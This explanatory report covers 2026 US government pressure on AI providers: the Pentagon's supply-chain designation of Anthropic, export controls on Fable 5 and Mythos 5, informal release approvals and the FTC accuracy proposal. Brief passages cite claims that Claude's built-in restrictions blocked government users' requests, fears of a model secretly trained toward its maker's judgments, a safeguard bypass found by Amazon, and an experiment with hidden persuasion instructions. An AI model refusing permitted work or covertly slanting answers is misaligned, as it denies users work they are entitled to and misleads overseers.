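Hegseth relied on two laws, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that global technology supply chains left the military open to attack. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader.

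| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | An agency head, for that agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of a covered technology product |
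| Warning to the supplier | No advance warning, but officials must notify Congress | Notice and a chance to respond, which officials can delay in an urgent case |
| What officials can do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems, including as a subcontractor | Bar the agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
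| Result for Anthropic | A judge set the designation aside in August 2026 | A panel upheld the exclusion 2–1 in September 2026 |

The courts reached opposite results partly because the two definitions differ, though they also disagreed about whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The judge found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in § 3252, which is aimed at adversaries. Under the 2018 Act, the D.C. Circuit's majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, and wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under that reading, a provider that openly restricts how its model works can be a supply-chain risk even if it has no bad motive.

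Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also argues that Congress had different threats in mind and that the majority relied on a dictionary instead. Henderson pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being designated itself. If she is right, every supplier that argues with an agency over usage limits now has to consider that risk, even if no official mentions it.

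Neither law supports everything in Hegseth's post. Section 3252 gives him no power over other agencies, or over contractors whose work doesn't involve national security systems. The 2018 Act covers subcontracts only if they are for the agency's own work. An aircraft maker's use of Claude to answer questions about staff holidays falls outside both laws.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) made much the same point to reassure customers, telling them that the designation covered only Claude's direct use in Pentagon contracts. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, and its order quoted Amodei's words in discussing how uncertain Anthropic's losses were, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) shows. A provider in this position has to reassure customers that the damage is small, which makes it harder to convince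 a judge that the damage is large.

A designation can also lead cautious contractors to drop a company's products where the law doesn't require it, so an assessor who reads only the statutes will underestimate the pressure. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor whose engineers write code with Claude may not know which parts of that code end up in a Pentagon system, and dropping Claude may cost less than finding out.

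### The government's case

The government's main argument is that elected officials, not a software company, should decide how a democracy uses force. It reasons that voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a weapon or cut off its funding, but neither can remove a company's management. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

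This argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are good ones. If the military has to accept a supplier's ban on autonomous weapons, it may later have to accept another supplier's ban on helping a particular ally. Michael also said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, even if the company would always grant the exception.

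The government also argues that an AI model differs from a missile or a truck because its maker's judgments shape how it behaves. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of values and has disabled some tasks altogether, such as helping to make biological weapons. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

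Anthropic can't change a model that the Pentagon has already installed, but the Pentagon will need newer ones, and Anthropic decides how to train them. When the company claimed that it had no "kill switch", the majority replied that the military can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Government lawyers feared that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to act on "its moral and policy judgments". A contract offers weak protection against that, because the buyer may not discover the breach until the model fails during an operation.

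The same worry applies when a contractor builds Claude into something it sells to the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use by every contractor. In April, during the U.S. war with Iran, the court had also been reluctant to have judges manage how the military obtained AI.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another one. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals court the government can choose not to buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs. This is a good answer to the argument about democracy, because a supplier can't veto a military operation if the military can buy the same service from someone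 else. OpenAI's agreement showed how quickly it can do so.

The answer is weaker while the military still depends on the old supplier. But Amodei's offer to help the military switch partly solved that problem, and Trump had allowed six months for the change.

In response to the government's concern about retraining, Anthropic gave evidence that it can't view, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. In the district court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its concern about retraining therefore also applies to OpenAI and Google. The difference was that officials said they no longer trusted Anthropic.

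Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, so the Pentagon had some reason to care whether it could trust the company training its models. But both laws allow exclusion only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the district court found nothing in the record about which ones officials had considered. Obvious options included more testing or a second supplier for the most sensitive work.

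Anthropic had far more outside support. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil-liberties groups, trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Some of these supporters had commercial reasons to welcome a rival's exclusion but opposed it. At the hearing in May, Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

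Both sides' best arguments concern Pentagon systems. The government had good reasons to stop buying Claude for those systems, and a plausible reason to keep it out of contractors' work on them. These reasons don't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor couldn't use it for unrelated business. Those measures did little to protect a weapons system, but they greatly increased the harm a company would suffer for refusing the government.

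Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns the September ruling, agency heads can cite it against any supplier whose usage limits they consider a security risk.

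## Pressure through export controls and release approvals

A provider that turns down a government contract can still sell to other customers, but it can't sell a model that officials won't let it distribute. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company's most capable public model was unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Within weeks, OpenAI held back one of its own models at officials' request, although no law required it to.

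### Requests before any order

Officials were already influencing who could use Anthropic's models in the spring. Anthropic announced Mythos, a cybersecurity model, in April but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first offered it to 12 American technology and financial companies, under a programme named Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. About 40 more US software companies joined after Anthropic consulted security agencies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it.

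Trust suffered when Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more customers. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. (Some news outlets named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless.) Officials asked Anthropic to cut the company off, and it quickly did. The White House says it threatened export controls over this, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while a source close to Anthropic says the company acted without any such threat. On either account, officials were by then approving and removing a private company's customers, though no law gave them that role.

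On 2 June President Trump signed an order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", that made this cooperation more formal. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to write classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

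The process is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had pushed for this approach because he thinks licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator.

### The shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, a week later, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

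A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the release several times beforehand and they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic itself has said that it had the government's explicit approval. The difference matters because a voluntary process need not produce a written decision, and a company that treats silence as consent has no record of approval if officials change their minds.

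Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

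Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and one official said they failed. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the problem. At 1 p.m. in Washington, according to an Anthropic source, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not explain.

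According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence for a named item. Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

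The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison was running a script that queried Fable about once a minute, and its first failed query came at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's older models kept working.

An assessor should therefore find out whether a provider can separate its users by nationality. If it can, it would lose only its foreign users under an order like this. But it has to collect proof of identity from everyone to do so, which creates a new store of personal data that a government might later demand.

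### How the controls ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter left the controls on Fable in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, for users the government had accepted. Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable, the public version, returned the next day.

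In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) specifies that the company would give government evaluators early access to important new models and their safeguards, supply computing power for official testing, and send officials its threat reports before publishing them.

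Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are also secret, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic is keeping them.

Anthropic also changed the assistant by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99 percent of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also block a larger number of harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model. This is unusually good evidence of government pressure changing what an assistant does, because the provider described both the pressure and the change.

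The change concerned security. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a phrase that could cover much more than hacking. But none of the published commitments deals with political answers, and there is no public evidence that officials asked for changes to those answers.

### Whether using a model is an export

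The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology. Lutnick's first letter relied on section 4817(b)(1) of that act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on section 744.22(b) of the department's export regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

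The department had often sent "is informed" letters before, for example to stop companies selling chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The models' hacking abilities gave Commerce a reason to worry about foreign spies, but they don't explain why a rule about military intelligence in a few countries should stop a Canadian accountant from using Fable.

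The bigger legal problem is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Canada uses an assistant, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers and only text crosses the border. Inside the United States, the export rule for sharing technology with foreign staff also covers other foreign nationals, but only if the technology is "released" to them. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives technology, but an ordinary user never sees the weights.

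The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the department didn't yet have that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument that could help the government, based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough use can transfer a model's abilities, access starts to look like a release. But under the regulations, giving a program's machine-readable form to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It would be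 strange to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) offers another legal argument. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself qualify. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, though he wrote before the letter became public. His argument works best for a ban on dangerous answers. To justify cutting off all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter also targeted the models and did not mention particular answers.

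Anthropic complied with the order while objecting to it. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argues that the order goes beyond the export statute and that Fable's answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some controls.

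Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case has been reported as of early December 2026. The government can argue that the court has nothing left to cancel, though Legion can reply that Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing them. Until a court decides the question, Commerce can use the same theory against another provider.

The government can also act quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Commerce doesn't need their formal approval to tell a company that it needs a licence. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making major policy through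 private letters to individual companies.

### A security emergency or a punishment

Officials describe the episode as a quick response to a serious risk. Sacks said Fable's safeguards had failed in a way that could give users a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its product on sale over safety. Several facts support the government's account. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to want its models banned. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before they ordered anything, and they lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic added a safeguard.

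Others suspect that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the two courts involved later found "unlawful retaliation". Defense Secretary Hegseth said the export controls proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Officials also complained to Axios about how the company talked to them. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

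The best evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is that it singled the company out. Anthropic tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. None of those models faced export controls. An official said this was because no rival had passed the bar set by Mythos. That is a good reason to worry about Mythos in general, but Anthropic says Amazon's method did not give anyone access to Mythos's special abilities.

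Officials may have feared that somebody would extend the method, but they have published nothing to show whether they tested that possibility. Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said that the government assesses the risks of leading models itself, citing Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Weak safeguards supposedly justified the order, yet Anthropic says that researchers at the same centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

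Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings.

Two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, which suggests that their worry about hacking was not just a pretext for hurting Anthropic. But they only asked OpenAI, while they gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and threatened it with prosecution. The difference may reflect how the two companies responded, since OpenAI agreed to its request and, by the government's account, Anthropic had turned one down.

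Officials were probably motivated by both fear of what Mythos could do and distrust of Anthropic. Fear is enough to explain why they acted that week, but it explains much less well why they banned users in allied countries and gave Anthropic so little information. Distrust may have made them more willing to do both, though haste could have had the same effect. The most useful evidence would be internal records showing what officials knew about rival models on 12 June and which narrower measures they considered.

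### Approval without a licensing law

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It showed the model to the government first and, at officials' request, released it initially to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch, a phrase quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The White House denied approving the launch.

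Staging a release like this can be reasonable. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, a few weeks' head start lets banks and network operators fix theirs before criminals can use the model. OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step and may have thought it sensible. Anthropic objected to the June order but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by law.

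But OpenAI was answering a request two weeks after the government had shown what could happen to a company that refused one. When a member of Congress later asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the June order's process. The order doesn't require companies to submit their models, but this separate power makes it risky not to.

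A government request to delay a release can be worse for a provider than a licensing law. Under a licensing law, the company can normally read the criteria and challenge a refusal. If it agrees to a request instead, it has no refusal to appeal, and officials can truthfully say that it chose to wait. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

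In July, reports described government influence over who gets new models first, as well as when they are released. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that officials were deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic had previously chosen its own partners through Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. That week the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and a source told CNBC that it would choose the partners for new releases, according to Quartz (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, and the White House describes participation as voluntary.

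These claims rest on anonymous sources, so they are weaker evidence than Lutnick's letters or OpenAI's own statement about GPT-5.6. If they are right, officials have gained a power that is easy to abuse, because a company with early access can use better software than its competitors for weeks. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, imagines officials giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding it from the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a secret list would make it hard to detect.

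The administration finished the framework required by the June order at the start of August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House. It decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main terms from press reports and people familiar with the process:

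- **Models covered.** The framework applies to closed models, meaning those whose weights the company keeps to itself, if they are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that neither term had a clear definition.
- **Review.** Companies can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and officials from several agencies examine it.
- **Security.** The model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the company's own staff face limits on using it.

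The limits on staff would fill a gap, since a powerful model can do damage inside a company before the public sees it. They would also let a government review slow the company's own research.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Their makers may face fewer delays, but some worry customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. The gap includes the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington. An export order couldn't do much about those either, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

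Keeping the review framework secret helps the companies that took part in the discussions. They know roughly what officials will test and can plan their releases around it, while smaller developers have to guess. Stan (2026) describes this advantage in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions that outsiders couldn't answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

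No official text is known to have appeared by early December, so an outsider who sees a provider delay a model can't tell from the public rules whether officials asked for the delay. The provider would know, so an assessor should ask it when it first showed the model to the government, what officials asked it to change, and whether they added anyone to the list of early users or removed anyone from it.

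## Pressure through investigations and informal demands

Officials can also press a provider without ordering it to do anything. They can cite an answer from its assistant that they dislike, mention a power they have over the company and ask for an explanation. They don't have to ask for a different answer, because the company can work out what would satisfy them.

Suppose a company expects to spend $3 million on lawyers and staff time to answer a demand for documents, and sees a 5 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost it another $100 million. Resisting then costs $8 million on average. Changing how the assistant answers one question might take an engineer a few days, and most users would never notice. The company can be nearly sure that it would win in court and still find the change cheaper. But users may lose trust in the assistant if the change becomes public, and other officials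 may send their own demands once they see that the first one worked.

Technology companies have already complied with informal government demands. Techdirt reports that Pam Bondi, while US attorney general, got Meta and Apple to remove groups and apps she disliked, and that a court found her demands violated the First Amendment.

### The Missouri letters

The clearest example involving AI assistants dates from 9 July 2025, when Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent letters to four companies about how chatbots ranked presidents on antisemitism. A conservative group, MRC Free Speech America, had asked six chatbots for the rankings. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey complained that three had put Trump last and one had refused to answer (Missouri Attorney General, 2025). He thought this disregarded "objective historical facts", such as Trump's decision to move the US embassy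 in Israel to Jerusalem.

Bailey asked whether the company had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe the algorithms did so in practice. He also requested documents explaining Trump's ranking, and all documents about suppressing or downranking any input to produce a "deliberately curated response". Developers routinely filter the text they train on, so the request about inputs could cover almost everything a company has written about building its model.

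The letter asked for "voluntary compliance" within about 30 days, but it mentioned two ways the company could suffer. The first was Missouri's Merchandising Practices Act, which bans false advertising and other deception. Bailey argued that the companies sold their assistants as neutral sources of fact and delivered bias. That claim could be sound if a company had promised neutrality and secretly broken the promise, but the letter to Microsoft quotes no advertisement. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is also an opinion, and someone who gives Trump full credit for moving the embassy can still rank him last for other reasons.

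The second was the possible loss of a federal "safe harbor", meaning Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. The law doesn't require political neutrality, and a state attorney general can't revoke it. It also may not cover text that a company's own model writes.

Bailey's office also contradicted itself. Its letter to Microsoft listed Copilot among the three chatbots that ranked Trump last. The Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, lists the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. Bailey may therefore have demanded that Microsoft explain an answer Copilot never gave.

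Bailey's one good argument was that if a company had secretly trained its assistant to disfavour a politician, its internal documents would probably be the best proof, and an attorney general is well placed to get them. But he announced the letters as a response to a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President", a strange description of a consumer protection case. Platformer pointed out that he also sent nothing to Musk's xAI, although Grok had been calling itself "MechaHitler".

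Missouri had earlier sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts. Kazaryan and Haek, of The Future of Free Speech, quote Missouri's complaint, which accused federal officials of using "threats of adverse government action" to censor viewpoints. They think Bailey was now attempting the same thing. The Supreme Court rejected the earlier case in 2024 because Missouri and the other plaintiffs could not prove that the government's pressure had harmed them.

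Missouri never sued the AI companies, and Bailey has since left office, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*. It is not publicly known whether any of the companies handed over documents or changed an answer. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or didn't respond when Platformer asked about the letters. Bailey could get results without suing. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, points out that such demands can turn up emails in which employees insult conservatives, and officials can publish those emails to shame the company into changing its policies.

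### Pressure from both parties

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products. Congress can legitimately investigate that, but a subpoena from a political opponent of the last administration can also make a company nervous about the answers its assistant gives now.

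On 23 July 2025, the day Trump signed the "Woke AI" order, Democratic senator Edward Markey sent nearly identical letters to the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He urged each company to "fight this unconstitutional executive order" and defend its right to free speech (Senator Markey's office, 2025). Markey argued that Republicans were mistaking "fact-based outcomes" for bias, so he too had a view about which answers the assistants should give.

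Markey's letters were still much milder than Bailey's. He mentioned no power over the companies, asked for no documents and set no deadline, and his party didn't control the Senate. A company could ignore him with little risk. The same letter from a committee chair who can issue subpoenas could put much more pressure on the company.

Republicans make a more serious complaint about a Colorado law that tries to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Trump administration says the law forces companies to distort accurate results. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when state laws like this one conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The order led to a proposal that could affect almost everything a provider does to shape its assistant's answers.

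### The FTC's accuracy proposal

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a point that mattered to the consumer's decisions. Nobody disputes that the ban applies to AI products. In a comment on the proposal, Sayyed (2026) lists recent cases, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer.

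In July 2026 the FTC proposed to go further. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC argues that companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answers they can, so consumers expect accuracy. It concludes that a company is probably deceiving consumers if it deliberately steers its system towards another goal without telling them. The proposal excludes ordinary mistakes but covers undisclosed steering whatever the company's reason for it.

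The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains its model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". It also mentions companies that change answers because of public pressure, their own political preferences or a state law such as Colorado's. It cites xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" as evidence of what companies promise, according to PPC Land (2026). A company can avoid liability by telling users about its other goals, but the disclosure has to be prominent and lasting, so a line in the terms of service is not enough.

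Deliberate slant in an assistant's answers is a real problem because users who don't check are unlikely to notice it. The FTC cites a finding that people accept an assistant's answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, points to research showing that people trust AI systems more when the systems sound confident, even when that confidence is unjustified (FDD, 2026).

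Critics doubt that the FTC has found anyone doing this. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the exception is a conventional case about a company that exaggerated what its product could do. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Fentonmiller complains that the FTC identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer.

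The central legal dispute is whether the FTC can enforce a promise of accuracy without deciding which answers are accurate. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Kevin Moriarty (2026), who advised a previous FTC chair, thinks the FTC's theory is narrower than its political language suggests. On his reading, the FTC would police companies' claims about their models but not the models' output. A company could build an openly left-wing assistant as long as it didn't imply that the assistant was neutral.

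Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, reply that the FTC can't judge the claim without judging the answers. They point to a 2004 petition asking the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman refused because he would have had to evaluate the news itself. They also cite a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court rejected Texas's attempt to correct what it saw as political imbalance on social media.

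This objection is strongest when the promise is vague. The FTC can check whether a company broke a promise not to train its model on customers' private messages, but it has no comparable way to check whether an answer about affirmative action is "the best output". Even Moriarty is uneasy about relying on implied promises, because the FTC rejected a similar theory in an earlier case, *International Harvester*, for having almost no limits.

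Providers also warn users that their assistants make mistakes. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, quotes OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%" and argues that the FTC may have no broken promise to enforce. That answers only part of the FTC's case, because a company can warn users about errors without disclosing that it has deliberately slanted an answer.

The National Consumer Law Center, another critic, says in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly assumes that work to remove bias makes AI less accurate. The FTC's claim that federal law overrides conflicting state laws is also weak, since a company could follow Colorado's law and tell its users so.

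The FTC approved its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) by 2 votes to 0 and took comments until 31 July. At the end of August, the government's official record still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and no final version is known to have appeared by early December. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads existing law. But companies can react before then, and Steptoe has already suggested that they consider whether they properly document decisions about steering their models.

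### How one rule could do both

Suppose OpenAI had responded to Bailey by quietly training ChatGPT to rank Trump higher. OpenAI would then have changed the assistant to satisfy an attorney general, which users hadn't asked for, and hidden the change from them. The FTC's theory would cover that, as well as a company that gave its customers an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their political views, as researchers did in the stealth-persuasion experiment. An honest regulator could use the theory to expose the covert influence that governments might seek.

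Suppose a provider finds that its assistant gives women worse advice about heart attacks because older research mostly studied men, and retrains the assistant to make it more accurate. An official who dislikes the project could say the company was correcting a "historical injustice" and demand its training records. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line on bias "may be difficult to draw", so the company couldn't be sure of its legal position until it had paid for a defence.

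Which of these uses prevails would depend on who chooses the cases. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said public comments would help produce a policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI (FTC, 2026). The commission has no members left from the other party who could object. Ferguson had previously opposed sending a complaint about Snap's AI chatbot to the Justice Department, partly on free-speech grounds. That complaint is secret, but around the same time several states accused Snap of falsely presenting the chatbot as safe for children. Moriarty finds it hard to reconcile Ferguson's two positions. A later commission could reverse the priorities and use the same theory against Grok.

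The FTC has already used similar reasoning on another company. According to the Cato Institute's public comment, the FTC warned Apple News in February 2026 that its choice of articles might deceive users.

A narrower rule would keep much of the benefit. If a provider publishes its assistant's instructions, the FTC could check whether it really uses them without deciding how any president should rank.

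### Ordinary enforcement

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. They relied on consumer protection laws, as Bailey had. But according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), they alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also alleged that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

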